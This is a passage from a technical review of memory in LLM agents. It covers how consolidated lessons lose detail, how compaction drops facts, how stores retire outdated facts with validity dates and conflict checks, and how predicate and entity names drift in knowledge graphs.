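In the second failure, a lesson loses the conditions under which it applies. One ScienceWorld entry recommends a lighter, fire or oven for changing the state of a substance, but these don't work for freezing, which is also a change of state. A WebShop routine had the agent keep turning pages until a suitable item appeared, without specifying what counted as suitable or when to stop. When the researchers removed that one routine, the number of perfect purchases out of 50 rose from 7 to 14 for GPT-5.4-mini and from 18 to 23 for GPT-5-mini.

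Ratings can also stop reflecting the lessons they are attached to. In a memory system called ExpeL, one ALFWorld entry began as specific advice about examining objects with a lamp or other tool. Edits gradually turned it into advice to prioritise actions that advance the current goal, which would apply to almost any task. Its vote count still rose from 28 to 99, because the system counted each edit as a vote and never reset the total. Anyone relying on the votes would have judged the least informative rule in the store to be the best.

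The third failure is overfitting to a narrow stream. When the model kept receiving puzzles of one type, it still solved exact repeats but failed on simple variations. Some ScienceWorld lessons were similarly narrow, such as one about testing "unknown substance B" rather than unknown substances in general.

Other researchers have found related problems without repeating the same experiment. *When Should Agents Remember?* (2026) reports that lessons written one after another accumulate errors, that broad lessons do more harm than specific ones, and that narrowing a lesson's scope can often repair it. *Use and Disuse* (2026) gives a more encouraging example from ALFWorld, in which a lesson about desk lamps gained support from new episodes and kept its usable content through repeated consolidation, while incidental details faded. This single illustrated run shows that good consolidation is possible,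 but not how common it is.

### The case for keeping episodes

Zhang and colleagues tested a remedy that keeps raw episodes in one store and lessons in another. At each step, the agent may keep an episode, delete an entry or consolidate several episodes into a lesson. They compared this with a version that had to consolidate every time and kept no episodes, and with one that could keep and delete episodes but never consolidate them.

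Agents that could choose whether to consolidate mostly kept episodes, and according to the paper they were about twice as accurate as agents that had to consolidate. Agents that could not consolidate at all did just as well, and agents with only lessons never did better than agents with no memory. The benefit therefore seems to come from the episodes rather than the freedom to choose. A separate ten-run experiment compared update rules. When memory was updated after every puzzle, models that decided when to consolidate did slightly better than models that were forced to, but they did worse when it was updated in batches of eight.

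Logs of past episodes also worked well outside the puzzles. On ALFWorld, GPT-5.4-mini averaged 91% over four repeats with such a log, and between 57% and 75% with three consolidation methods. A model had summarised each episode in these logs once, so the comparison favours summarising an episode once over merging many episodes repeatedly. It doesn't show that a word-for-word record is best. The logs also did not always score highest. With Claude Haiku 4.5 on AppWorld, ACE scored 74% and the best log 70%.

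The researchers do not regard raw logs as a lasting solution, because a log grows without limit as the agent works and separate cases are hard to combine into a method for a new problem. The survey *From Long Context to Selective Memory* (2026) similarly warns that a system that only writes and retrieves gradually fills with "historical noise".

*Can an LLM dream?* (Zou, 2026) shows how much an agent with limited memory can lose if it does not consolidate. Claude Opus 5.5 went through ten simulated days of conversation, each about 130,000 tokens long, with a memory that could hold 117,000 tokens by the end. It later answered 76% of factual questions correctly when it had rewritten its memory every night, but only 14% when it had just kept the most recent messages that fitted. Zou did not test a searchable archive of all ten days, which might have done much better than 14%.

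Episodes can preserve mistakes as well. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (2026) describes how a faulty rule can shape an agent's later actions, which the agent then records and learns from again. Deleting the rule leaves those episodes in the log. *Don't Just Trust Your Memory* (2026) describes a compromise that keeps each lesson linked to its evidence and separately counts the tasks that the agent fails because of memory and those that memory helps it solve. A single average can hide the difference, as it did with the 33 puzzles.

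### Repeated compaction and retelling

When the context window fills up during a long task, an agent's model also summarises what has happened so far and continues from the summary. This is called context compaction. *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) points out that whatever the summary leaves out no longer reaches the model in that session.

No summary can be safe for every later question. *KVMem* (2026) explains that if C(H) is the summary of a history H and C loses information, there can be two histories for which

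C(H₁) = C(H₂), although H₁ ≠ H₂

Suppose that in H₁ Norden changed its standing payment terms to 45 days, while in H₂ it allowed 45 days for one order. Both histories could be summarized as "Norden has flexible payment terms". Even a better model couldn't tell from that summary alone which history happened, so it couldn't answer a question that depends on the difference.

*Facts as First Class Objects* (2026) reports a test in which Claude compressed 2,000 pharmacology facts about 37-fold and then answered questions on 20 of them. It got 8 right and reported that the other 12 were missing. The test therefore found lost facts but no wrong answers, though the sample is small. Even if the true error rate were 10%, there would be about a one in eight chance of seeing no errors in 20 questions.

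Repeated compaction does not always hurt. *CompAct-Bench* (2026) found that later compactions did more damage in search tasks, while coding results improved. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) compared five methods with four frontier models on three long benchmarks. None of the methods, including one that saved the full earlier context to a file, consistently beat the model's ordinary summary. Saving the context helps only if the task depends on old details and the agent looks them up. In coding tasks, the project's files may already hold most of what the agent needs.

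Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, studied what happens when models repeatedly edit the same files. They gave 19 models real documents from 52 fields and asked for pairs of edits that should cancel out, such as splitting an accounting ledger by expense category and then merging it back in date order. After ten pairs, the three best models had corrupted an average of about 25% of the content, and the average for all 19 was about 50%. Python code was the exception, and 17 of the models preserved it almost perfectly.

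The damage slowed over time. GPT-5.4 scored 94.3% after the first pair of edits. If every later pair had lowered its score by the same proportion, it would have finished at about 56%, but it finished at 71.5%. Tools for editing files and running code did not help, and with them it finished at 68.3%.

In transmission-chain experiments, a model retells a text, another model retells the result, and so on. *LLM as a Broken Telephone* (2025) mainly used translation and found that small changes add up over the chain. Stricter prompts and a lower temperature, which makes the choice of words less random, reduced the distortion but did not remove it. *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game* (2024) found that retold texts move towards attractors, forms that a chain tends to approach whatever text it starts from. The pull was stronger for toxicity than for length. In a preliminary 50-step chain in *Cultural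 evolution in populations of Large Language Models* (2024), the word "magic" survived almost to the end, while "learn" disappeared after a few retellings.

These experiments used older models that passed on texts with no original to check, so the distortion rates don't transfer to agent memory. Attractors might still help explain why the ALFWorld lessons became near-copies of each other and why the ExpeL rule ended up as generic planning advice.

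### From procedures to facts

Most of the lessons Zhang and colleagues studied are procedures, which can still help when they are somewhat vague. A fact can become useless when it loses detail, as when a note changes 45 days to "flexible" and no longer gives a due date. But an agent can often copy a fact from one document and leave it alone, whereas it has to generalise from several episodes to learn a procedure. The experiments show that repeated rewriting can destroy useful information, but their percentages are a poor guide to how quickly a store of facts would decay.

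*Memory Is a Derivation* (Liu and Zhao, 2026) measured errors in notes drawn from long conversations over four rounds of rewriting with two models. The share of notes with the wrong timing rose from 7–8% to 70–91%, and the share that misstated whether an event was planned, uncertain or finished rose from 12–16% to 78–93%. The set of notes and some settings also changed between rounds, so Liu and Zhao describe this as a trend and do not attribute it to rewriting alone.

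A single write can introduce the same kind of error. In one example, a woman hopes to set up a sports academy, but the note records that she is building it. Verb forms can also matter, and *Memory Consolidation Flattens the Temporal Shape of User Facts* (2026) tests whether notes preserve them. Changing "Norden is giving us 45 days" to "Norden gives 45 days" makes what may be a temporary arrangement sound like a standing term.

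Other stores of facts have held up better. *Remember Before You're Asked* (2026) describes a conversation memory that lowers the weight of poor entries without deleting them and links its summaries to their sources. In a test on three long conversations, its question-answering score rose from 48.7 without consolidation to 53.9 after five rounds, then fell to 53.5 after eight. The paper attributes the drop to too much merging. In Zou's experiment, facts that had been in memory for ten nights were no harder to recall than newer ones. Both systems can change individual entries without changing the rest, which fits the finding that in-place rewriting is risky, but neither study tested whether this explains its results.

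The advice to consolidate less often may also need adjusting when the memory stores facts. *Are We Ready For An Agent-Native Memory System?* (2026) found that cautious merging worked better on conversations than either delayed writing or coarse summaries. Waiting for a larger batch gives a model more evidence for a general lesson, but an agent may need a new fact within hours.

Consolidation is also poor at filtering out plausible errors. Zou altered 40% of the messages before each nightly rewrite. When the altered messages contained passages from *Moby-Dick*, the model excluded them as out of place, but when they contained believable wrong details, it often stored those as facts. On questions where at least one message still held the correct answer, the agent was right only 40% of the time, compared with 75% when Zou left the messages unaltered.

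## Experiments on outdated facts and ways to retire them

A memory store that keeps every fact in its original wording can still mislead an agent, because old facts stay beside the ones that replaced them. For example, a search for Norden's payment period can return both 30 days and 45 days. Several experiments in 2026 measured how often a model then gives the old value, and others tested ways to retire the old fact.

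### When the old and new facts arrive together

In *When Retrieval Is Not Enough*, Poikarayil, Babu and colleagues (2026) used a history of 455 numbered statements in which a higher-numbered statement replaces any lower-numbered one that conflicts with it. Of their 100 questions, 74 concerned a fact with an older version in the history. Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, answered each question after reading statements chosen by a keyword search. It answered 45% correctly when it read about four statements (64 tokens) and 32% when it read about 34 (512 tokens). The search returned the newest statement every time, so the model always had the update.

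On the 74 questions with an older version, accuracy fell from 26% to 12%. The shorter set of results already contained both versions, so the extra text didn't introduce the old one. It probably lowered accuracy by making an already difficult choice between them harder.

The researchers then isolated the effect of the old fact by always giving the model four statements. One set held the newest statement and three unrelated ones. In the other, the old version replaced one of the unrelated statements. The prompt explained that higher-numbered statements were newer. The swap cut accuracy from 100% to 44.6% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 100% to 87.8% for the larger Qwen3-14B. In all 50 new errors, the model gave the old value.

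The facts in this test are invented, but the old value is often true in the real world. For example, the history first credits *The Marriage of Figaro* to Pierre Beaumarchais and later to Thomas Kyd. Training alone doesn't explain the errors, since both models answered "Thomas Kyd" when they saw only the new statement. But training may have made the models more likely to give the old value, so the effect could be smaller for a private fact such as Norden's terms.

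*StaleBench* (Murshed, 2026) uses real facts that changed between 2010 and 2020, such as an athlete's team. Without memory, Qwen2.5-14B answered only 9% of the questions correctly and GLM-4.6 answered 24%. The paper compares two memory stores, one that had deleted the older versions of each fact and one that kept them and returned them further down the list. For each of the 468 questions, both stores returned the same first result, which was the current fact 99% of the time. Qwen2.5-14B answered 98% of questions correctly when the older versions were deleted and 33% when they were kept. GLM-4.6 scored 98% and 68%.

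The models got no dates in this comparison, so they had no sound way to choose between versions of a fact. Qwen2.5-14B seems to have relied on the order of the results. Sorting them by date put the current fact first for 93% of questions, up from 46%, but lowered the model's accuracy by 23 points. When Murshed gave the model the results in reverse order, sorting raised its accuracy by 14 points.

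Showing the year beside each statement almost removed the difference between the two stores. Qwen2.5-14B then scored 98% with either one, and GLM-4.6 scored 97% and 96%. A store can therefore keep old facts with little harm if the dates are correct and shown to the model.

### Stronger models and misleading dates

Stronger models handle plain updates well. In *Supersede*, Patel (2026) put whole invented conversations in the context window and found that frontier models scored 100% on explicit updates, such as a user saying they have moved again and now live in Atlanta. GPT-5.4 scored 92% on 78 harder questions from LongMemEval, a benchmark of long conversations with less explicit updates.

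GPT-5.4's score fell to 77% when it had to rely on its own notes, which it rewrote after each session and had to keep within 300 characters. GPT-4.1-mini's score fell from 82% to 63%. Many of the errors came from lost facts rather than outdated ones. For example, when asked where Rachel had moved, GPT-5.4 replied that it had no information about her. The limit of 300 characters allows only about 50 words, so the test partly measures the effect of limited space.

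Patel checked this by giving GPT-4.1-mini 25 of the questions with about 48 sessions of conversation instead of two. Accuracy fell from 68% to 28% and stayed at 28% when the notes could be 24 times longer. With the extra space, four wrong answers became right and four right answers became wrong, but a sample this small could hide a moderate benefit. Training a 3-billion-parameter model on invented updates helped a little, raising its correct answers from 7 to 13 out of 78 in a single training run.

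Larger models are not always better at ignoring outdated facts, however. *The Memory Trust Gap* (Hu and Ramachandran, 2026) tested four Qwen3 models ranging from 0.6 billion to 8 billion parameters. In a typical prompt, a current calendar entry placed a meeting in Room B and an old note placed it in Room A. The smallest model followed a plain old note 19% of the time, and the other three practically never did. The researchers then made the note look more current, for example by giving it a later date than the calendar entry. With the most convincing version, the smallest model followed the note 63% of the time and the largest followed it every time.

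Dating one note a day later than another was enough to produce most of the effect. The larger models were better at reading dates, which may be why a wrong date misled them more. Llama models with 3 billion and 8 billion parameters also favored notes with later dates much more than a 1-billion-parameter Llama model did.

Trusting the later note is often sensible, so this is mainly a warning about stores that attach the wrong dates. Consolidation can easily introduce such errors. For example, the note about Norden's flexible terms is dated August, although its content comes from March and June.

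Hu and Ramachandran also compared two remedies. Attaching a source and date to each entry raised accuracy from 41% to 95% for the largest model, but only from 43% to 72% for the 1.7-billion-parameter model. Removing the outdated entry before the prompt reached the model brought every model's accuracy to at least 95%. Removal is therefore more dependable, provided the system can identify which entry is outdated.

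### When overwriting does not help

Overwriting an old value with the new one is the simplest way to remove it, but in a test in *TEPA* (Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026), it worked no better than keeping every memory. A simulated agent repeatedly chose a tool for a type of task and remembered what had worked. Partway through, a different tool became the right one, without notice to the agent. In the phase after the change, an agent that kept every memory and one that overwrote old memories with new ones both succeeded in 21% of tasks, while an agent with no memory succeeded in 31%.

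Overwriting failed because the agent saved only its successes. When it looked up the old tool, used it and failed, it saved nothing, so the old entry remained and led to the same choice next time. The agent without memory did better because it had no entry leading it to the wrong tool.

TEPA, the researchers' own system, also counts evidence against an entry. If s observations have supported the entry and f have contradicted it, its estimated reliability is

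q = (s + 1) / (s + f + 2)

TEPA withdraws an entry once q falls below 0.3, after at least five observations. This rule alone would react slowly when a well-established fact changes. An entry with 40 successes would need 95 failures before q fell below 0.3. TEPA therefore also withdraws an entry when its recent success rate drops below 0.34, which can happen after as few as three observations. TEPA succeeded in 95% of tasks after the change, and most of its errors came in the first few attempts.

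A cruder method, which cleared the memory after failures, reached 80%. Much of the benefit therefore comes from simply dropping the failed entry. Fixed programs rather than a language model made the choices in these runs, so the figures describe the update rules and are not a forecast of how often a real agent would succeed.

Overwriting works much better when the new value arrives as a plain statement. On the numbered statements that Poikarayil and colleagues used, overwriting and TEPA both scored 89%, while a store that kept everything scored 58%. *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?* (2026) also found that overwriting did about as well as tracking a probability for each value, though on a benchmark that rarely contains contradictory evidence.

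An invoice that gives Norden's terms as 45 days is a plain statement of this kind. But suppose the agent pays on day 45 and then receives a late-payment notice that mentions no period. The notice contains no new value to write, so a store that only overwrites would keep the 45 days. A system that counts failures could mark the entry as less reliable, if it had recorded that it used the entry to schedule the payment. The agent might still pay late several times before the system withdrew the entry, and the system could withdraw a correct entry if Norden had sent the notices by mistake.

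### Facts that lapse without a correction

A fact can become outdated without a new value or a failure drawing attention to it. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) presents 400 scenarios in which a later remark undermines an earlier fact without mentioning it. For example, a user who lives in Seattle may talk about setting up utilities for a new apartment in Portland. In other scenarios, the effect is indirect, as when a user who cycles to work breaks a leg.

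The researchers asked about each scenario in three ways. They used a direct question about whether the old fact still held, a question that assumed it did, and an ordinary request, such as for a weekly commuting plan, whose answer depended on the change. The table shows the share of good answers, averaged over direct and indirect changes.

| Question | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.4 | CUPMem with GPT-4o-mini |
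|---|---|---|---|
| Asks whether the old fact holds | 80.5% | 22.0% | 90.0% |
| Assumes that the old fact holds | 22.0% | 2.0% | 76.5% |
| Makes an ordinary request | 63.0% | 23.0% | 37.5% |
| Overall | 55.2% | 15.7% | 68.0% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro was the best of the nine models tested without a memory system. It usually recognised an outdated fact when asked about it, but tended to go along with a question that assumed the fact was still true. GPT-5.4 did far worse on *STALE* than on Patel's test, where it scored 92%. An important difference is that a model has to infer the change in *STALE*, whereas a conversation in Patel's test usually contains the new value. The tests also differ in other ways, including length.

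Adding a memory system often made little difference. GPT-4o-mini scored 8.7% without a memory system and 6.0% with Zep. LightMem, the best of the existing systems, scored 17.8%. When new evidence arrived, LightMem found the matching old entry 60.5% of the time, but marked only 3.3% of those entries as needing an update. The old entries then stayed in the store alongside the new ones.

Some of the expected answers are debatable. In one example, a user who lives in Portland mentions relentless dry heat and a bark scorpion in their boot, and the system is expected to infer that they have moved. The user could also be travelling, and a careful assistant might ask. All the questions concern facts that should have lapsed, so the score does not penalise a system that retires too many facts.

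CUPMem, the researchers' own remedy, reviews older facts whenever a new session arrives, including those the session directly affects and related ones, such as a commute after a move. A model then keeps each fact, marks it as stale, replaces it or marks its current value as unknown. CUPMem was much better than Gemini 3.1 Pro at resisting false assumptions, but worse at handling ordinary requests.

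The "unknown" mark would be useful for Norden's payment terms. Suppose an email announces that Norden has joined a larger group and will adopt the group's standard supplier contract. The email puts both the 30-day and the 45-day payment periods in doubt but doesn't give a new one. With an unknown mark, the agent would look for the new contract instead of using the last period it had stored. The system can connect the email to the payment period only if it has recorded that payment terms depend on the supplier's contract, or if the model infers this.

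### Validity dates

Overwriting a fact also erases history that an agent may need later, for example to check an old invoice. Zep's Graphiti instead keeps the old fact and gives it an end date.

For Norden, the 30-day terms would apply from March until June, and the 45-day terms from June onwards. The agent would then use 30 days for an April invoice and 45 days for a September one. That would be correct if Norden changed its standing terms. If the 45 days applied only to a single order, the system would have retired a true fact. An employee could still restore it, because the entry still exists.

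Murshed tested Graphiti on 150 facts and found that it marked 157 of 179 replaced versions as no longer valid. However, its default search did not use these marks and returned old and new facts together. Ranking the valid facts first raised the share of correct answers from 59% to 89%. The table compares these results with those from a store that keeps everything and from Murshed's reimplementation of ERASE, a published method in which a model edits nearby entries whenever a new fact arrives. Qwen2.5-14B answered the questions in every case.

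| Memory system | Correct answers, full names | Correct answers, shortened names |
|---|---|---|
| Keep everything and search by similarity | 57.3% | 42.7% |
| Graphiti, default search | 59.3% | 43.3% |
| Graphiti, valid facts first | 89.3% | 77.3% |
| ERASE, with Qwen2.5-14B editing | 86.7% | 80.7% |
| ERASE, with GLM-4.6 editing | 98.0% | 81.3% |
| Overwriting with perfect matching | 100% | 95.3% |

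In the right-hand column, later statements used a shortened name, such as "Ebrard" for Marcelo Ebrard. Every system did worse in this column, because a system has to recognise that two statements are about the same fact before it can retire either of them. "Norden" and "Norden Ltd" pose the same problem.

Validity dates also require the agent to record when a fact became true. If the agent records November, when it scanned the 2019 contract, as the start date of that contract's terms, the system will mark the 45-day period as outdated and the 14-day period as current. If the agent uses the date in the contract itself, the system will correctly store the 14-day period as history.

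Tests often leave out late or backdated reports. *MoM* (2026), which describes another memory system that keeps old versions, tested only updates that arrived in order and left such reports to future work. The facts in Murshed's main tests also arrived in order with correct dates. When Murshed corrupted the dates or the arrival order in separate tests, every approach lost accuracy.

### Checking for conflicts when saving

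A system can mark an old fact as outdated only if it detects the conflict with the new one. MOSAIC, which Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2026) describe in *Accurate and Efficient Long-Term Memory for LLM Agents*, checks for conflicts each time it saves a fact. It finds the stored entries closest in meaning to the new fact, and a language model then checks whether the new fact contradicts any of them. If it does, the system updates the old entry, rejects the new one or flags both for a person to review, depending on which has stronger evidence.

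This could catch the Norden conflict even though the agents used different names. The search compares meanings, so searching with the June entry might find the March one, and the model could recognise both as payment periods for one supplier. MOSAIC would then have to weigh a signed contract against an invoice, which it can do only if the agents recorded those sources. It could miss a real change if it rejects the 45 days, or delete terms that still apply if it replaces the 30 days. Flagging both entries avoids these errors but takes an employee's time.

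To test the check, the researchers planted 50 errors in clinical guidelines on high blood pressure. One error raised the target from below 130/80 to below 160/100. MOSAIC caught 33 of the 50, while the best of six other systems caught seven. Part of this lead may come from the underlying models, since MOSAIC ran on a newer Qwen model and the others on GPT-4o.

The paper does not report a false-alarm rate for this test, and a system that flagged every statement would have caught all 50 errors. Planted errors also differ from outdated facts, which were correct when an agent saved them. The test shows that MOSAIC can detect many contradictions, but not that it would choose the correct statement when a fact has changed.

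About 60% of the misses were logical contradictions between entries too far apart in the graph for the search to compare them. The rest were mostly numbers that looked plausible. Norden's 30 and 45 days are both ordinary payment periods, so a similar check might accept either one. MOSAIC also added false information in about 3% to 4% of its updates on HaluMem, a benchmark that tests memory updates separately, compared with less than 0.5% for MemOS, a rival system.

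ERASE checks old entries each time it saves a new fact, and this check can delete true ones. A model reviews the five entries most similar to the new fact and decides whether to keep, rewrite or delete each one. When GLM-4.6 made these decisions, ERASE was the most accurate of the working systems in Murshed's table. When Qwen2.5-14B made them instead, it deleted 147 entries and rewrote 88 out of 1,630 decisions, and it sometimes deleted facts about people the new statement didn't mention. For 20 of the 150 facts tested, no version appeared in the search results afterwards.

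Similarly, a change to Norden's terms could lead a weak model to delete the terms of a supplier with a similar name. Marking an entry inactive is safer than deleting it because someone can undo the change. It also keeps a record of what the agent believed when it made an earlier payment.

### Withdrawing what depended on the old fact

Retiring a fact does not remove the conclusions that agents drew from it. The PACMI system (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) finds these conclusions by following recorded links. The researchers describe it as a form of truth maintenance for agent memory.

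If an employee establishes that Norden's 45 days applied only to one order, the payment schedule and October cash forecast based on that figure are in doubt too. PACMI would treat the three entries as follows:

1. A model compares the employee's correction with stored entries and marks the 45-day standing term as superseded.
2. The system follows a "supports" link to the payment schedule and marks it as needing verification.
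3. It follows a "used by" link to the cash forecast and keeps it only as history.

All three entries stay in the store. Retrieval favours active entries for questions about the present but can still return superseded ones for questions about the past. Before the agent answers, a separate step checks the question for outdated assumptions, as when an employee asks how to use Norden's 45 days.

In a test of 100 cases, each with six old entries, one new piece of evidence and three questions, PACMI made three errors in 300 answers, and the best rival made 29. Without the step that follows links, PACMI made 11 errors. This increase could be due to chance (p = 0.057), so the test gives only weak evidence that withdrawing derived entries improves answers.

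The check on the question mattered far more. On the 100 questions that assumed an outdated fact, PACMI made 50 errors without the check and three with it. The check can require an extra model call for every question, so an agent that answers many questions between updates could need many extra calls.

Following links may have added so little because each case was small. Each held only seven entries, including the new evidence, and the agent could read five. The new evidence was among those five 98.7% of the time, so the agent usually read the correction alongside any outdated conclusion. In a store with thousands of entries, a search for October's cash forecast might return the forecast without the correction. Withdrawal could matter more there, but the researchers have not tested it.

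Every case also used the same two-step chain, and the benchmark supplied the links. In practice, agents have to record the links themselves. If the August consolidation saved "Norden has flexible payment terms" without links to the March and June triples, PACMI could not reach the note, which would stay active after the 45 days had gone.

Following links can also retire entries that are still valid. If the agent had scheduled the payments for day 25, the schedule would be safe under either payment period, but PACMI would still mark it for verification and move the forecast into history. The benchmark could not measure this error, because every entry further along its chains was out of date. A mistake in the first step would spread along the same links. If the model wrongly treated the June invoice as replacing the standing 30-day period, the system would withdraw sound entries that depended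 on the March triple.

The experiment gives clearer support for keeping the old text. PACMI answered every question about the past correctly, while a rival method that had a model rewrite entries in place answered only 42% correctly. The rival method had identified every directly outdated entry, but it had overwritten the earlier values needed to answer those questions.

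## Experiments on drift in names and categories

Murshed shortened people's names to make old and new facts harder to match, but agents also vary names without prompting when they write facts. Several experiments in 2026 measured how much the names varied.

### Ten facts and three models

In *Attention Is Not Retention*, Zahn, Beton and Chana gave three models ten facts in ordinary sentences and asked them to restate each fact as an entity, a predicate and a value. The prompt fixed this format but let the model choose the predicate. The researchers had a predicate in mind for each fact, such as birth_place, and counted how often the model used it. They set the temperature to zero to minimise randomness.

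| Model | Each fact in a separate call | All ten facts in one call |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 70% | 70% |
| GPT-5.2 | 60% | 70% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 50% | 60% |

The paper's abstract gives a range of 40% to 70%, but the lowest figure in the results is 50%. Claude wrote `was_born_in` instead of `birth_place`, `founded_in` instead of `founded_year` and `is_on_floor` instead of `floor`. For the birthplace, GPT-5.2 chose `place_of_birth` and GPT-4o-mini chose `born_in`. These names are all sensible, but a store shared by the three models would have three predicates for birthplace, none of which is the `birth_place` that the researchers expected.

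The paper concludes that models name relations inconsistently even when they can see their own earlier choices. The test doesn't establish this, because it compared each model's names with the researchers' list, which the models never saw. A model that wrote was_born_in for every birthplace would be consistent and still have every birthplace marked wrong. Its earlier answers wouldn't help it guess the expected name either, which may be why putting all ten facts in one call helped so little.

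Ten facts is also a small sample. A score of seven out of ten is compatible with a true rate from about 40% to 90%, and each ten-point difference in the table represents a single fact. The paper still uses the mismatches in its formula for how errors compound, and the resulting estimate is probably too pessimistic for a store written by one model with stable habits.

The test gives better evidence that different models, and the person who designs the lookup, can easily choose different names. Often no single name is clearly right. *Predicate Renaming via Large Language Models* (2025) lists six names that models proposed for one relation between co-authors, including coauthoredResearchPaper, authoredTogether and coauthors. Four models scored the names. Each name averaged at least 0.5 out of 1, and two got full marks from all four models.

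Zahn and colleagues concede that developers can reduce the problem with structured output, which makes a model choose from a fixed list. If birth_place is the only permitted name for a birthplace, the model cannot write was_born_in. *Beyond Recall* (2026) describes such a system, with 46 permitted predicates and no way for the extraction step to add more. But Zahn and colleagues argue that an agent doing open-ended work will encounter relations that aren't on the list. Someone or something then has to name them, and those names can vary.

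They credit their own design, which also uses a fixed list, with 100% consistency. That figure follows from the design, not from a test of whether models choose the right term. A model restricted to a list will always use a listed name, but it may choose the wrong one or leave out a fact that fits none of them.

### How models report a correction

The same experiment tested corrections. Each model read a fact, such as Alice's phone number, then a later statement that it had changed, and answered a question about the current value. GPT-5.2 and GPT-4o-mini gave only the new value every time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 always mentioned both the old and new values, as in "Alice's phone was 555-1111, but it changed to 555-2222".

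The paper scores this as 0% for Claude, but the example answer is correct and a person would easily understand it. A program that copies the first number it finds could make an error. The result therefore shows a difference in how models phrase their answers, and is not evidence that Claude confused the old number with the new one.

Both statements were also in the prompt. If an agent had saved the new number under a different predicate, it might retrieve only the old one, and then no model could report the change.

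### Predicates across a whole graph

Rajah (2026) counted predicate names on a larger scale in a test of *post-graph-rag*, an open-source engine that turns documents into a knowledge graph. The test used four Wikipedia articles about Ada Lovelace, Charles Babbage and two of Babbage's machines. When Llama-3.3-70B chose its own predicates, the graph had 341 distinct predicates for 450 relations. The most common one appeared only six times, so a query for one type of relation would have found few matches.

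Rajah then put a list of 35 preferred terms in the prompt, and a program converted close variants such as "design" and "designs" to the listed form. The number of distinct predicates fell to 240 across 449 relations, and the share of relations with a listed predicate rose from 12% to 44%. The predicate "designed" now appeared 20 times.

The figure of 341 overstates naming drift, because many of those predicates describe different relations, such as funding someone and living somewhere. But the list removed about 100 names while the number of relations hardly changed, which suggests that many of those names were variants. The model may also have used some listed terms for relations they fit only loosely. More than half of the relations still had a predicate from outside the list.

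The choice of model mattered more than the list did. Rajah gave four models the same articles and the same 35 terms:

| Model | Relations | Distinct predicates | Relations with a listed predicate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 449 | 240 | 44% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 599 | 279 | 41% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 705 | 395 | 33% |
| gemma-4-31B | 417 | 44 | 94% |

Each row comes from a single run, but a difference as large as 44 against 395 is unlikely to be noise. Replacing gemma with MiniMax could make a team's vocabulary grow several times faster, even with the same documents. Gemma was more consistent but stored 41% fewer relations than MiniMax. Rajah attributes this to gemma's tendency to fit relations to the list, which loses finer distinctions.

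Business documents may need longer lists. Even with a list of 32 finance terms, five of Boeing's annual reports produced roughly 2,200 distinct predicates across 4,830 relations. Rajah expects users to extend the list for each field, and the software reports the most common unlisted predicates to help them.

### Split entities, pronouns and one-off names

The names of people and things also vary. A split entity is one person or thing that a graph stores as separate entries under different names, such as Babbage, Charles Babbage and C. Babbage, or Norden and Norden Ltd. An agent that looks up one entry misses the facts attached to the others.

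A model creates a pronoun entity, an entry with a name such as "he" or "his father", when it reads a passage without working out who the words refer to. Because "he" may refer to someone else in the next passage, the entry can combine unrelated facts about several people, whereas a split entity hides facts.

Rajah's first graph of the Wikipedia articles had six split entities and two pronoun entities. Both counts fell to zero when the model recorded each entity's other names and a program rejected pronouns. Rajah added the list of predicates after this, so the list does not explain the drop.

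The same method worked less well on fiction. After the system processed Alexandre Dumas's three d'Artagnan novels, the graph still had separate entries for "D'Artagnan", "Monsieur d'Artagnan" and "M. d'Artagnan the younger". It also failed to connect "The Son of Henry IV" with Louis XIII, which requires knowing history rather than just comparing spellings.

In the Boeing reports, the model also created entities such as "Boeing Company Q4 2005 net loss", a clear phrase that later reports are unlikely to repeat. This spread facts about one subject across dozens of entries. It also prevented later reports from replacing earlier facts, because the system replaces a fact only when the old and new facts link the same two entities. An agent that created an entity called "Norden June large-order terms" would have the same difficulty in October.

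Rajah changed the prompt so that the model had to check whether another document on the subject could use exactly the same name. The model then put periods and amounts in the relation instead of the name. For the questions whose results had worsened, the system retrieved between two and nine times as many relations as before, and later reports replaced eight earlier facts, up from five. There were only four questions, and some of the additional relations may not have been useful.

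### Categories

Models also vary the categories they assign. Karamete and Casten (2026) report in *Hidden relationships in a document-derived property graph* that a model will label the same entity Company in one paragraph and Organization in the next. A query for every company would then miss some of them. Their system merges such labels and keeps roles separate from types, so an engineer remains a Person with "Engineer" as an extra label. They observed this variation while building the system and do not count how often it occurs.

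In *Semantic Bundling*, Coscia, Hua and colleagues (2026) let GPT-5.2 define the categories and relations as it read. They found that this made the graph easy for people to read and saved them from designing a vocabulary for each set of documents. But one relationship can appear in many wordings, which they consider acceptable for exploring a graph but less suitable for exact queries. They give no counts of these variations.

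Abolhasani, Ba and colleagues (2026), in *Traceable Context-Enriched Knowledge Graph Generation with Induced Schemas*, describe a system that derives its own categories from documents. It produced 124 entity classes and 229 relation names when it processed three related technical standards separately, but only 64 classes and 156 relation names when it processed them together. The separate runs may have produced different names for the same things.

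But the totals for the separate runs appear to add three vocabularies together, so a class found in all three standards counts three times. In the joint run, 25 classes appeared in one standard, 21 in two and 18 in all three. If the separate runs had given every shared class exactly the same name, their total would have been

25 + (2 × 21) + (3 × 18) = 121

This is almost the 124 that the researchers report, so naming drift is not needed to explain the fall in the number of classes. The same may not be true of relation names, but the comparison does not separate new names from repeated ones.

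### What an exact lookup misses

Naming drift does the most obvious damage when an agent looks up a fact by its exact name. A query for birth_place finds nothing if the store has the birthplace under was_born_in. To the user, the agent seems to have forgotten the fact, although it is still in the store. The agent may then ask for it again and save it under yet another name.

A partial result is harder to notice than an empty one, which might at least make someone check. If an employee asks which suppliers allow more than 30 days to pay, a query for payment_terms could return a long and plausible list without Norden, whose 45-day term is stored under invoice_due.

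### Whether search can bridge the names

However, many agents do not depend on exact names. As in MOSAIC's check for conflicts, a similarity search may find entries with different names, and a capable model may then recognise the match. If this works reliably, varied names are untidy but mostly harmless.

Rajah compared post-graph-rag with LightRAG, a system that describes relations in free text. On Wikipedia articles, LightRAG used 460 different labels for 421 relations. Rajah still judged the two systems' answers to be comparable in quality, but did not score them.

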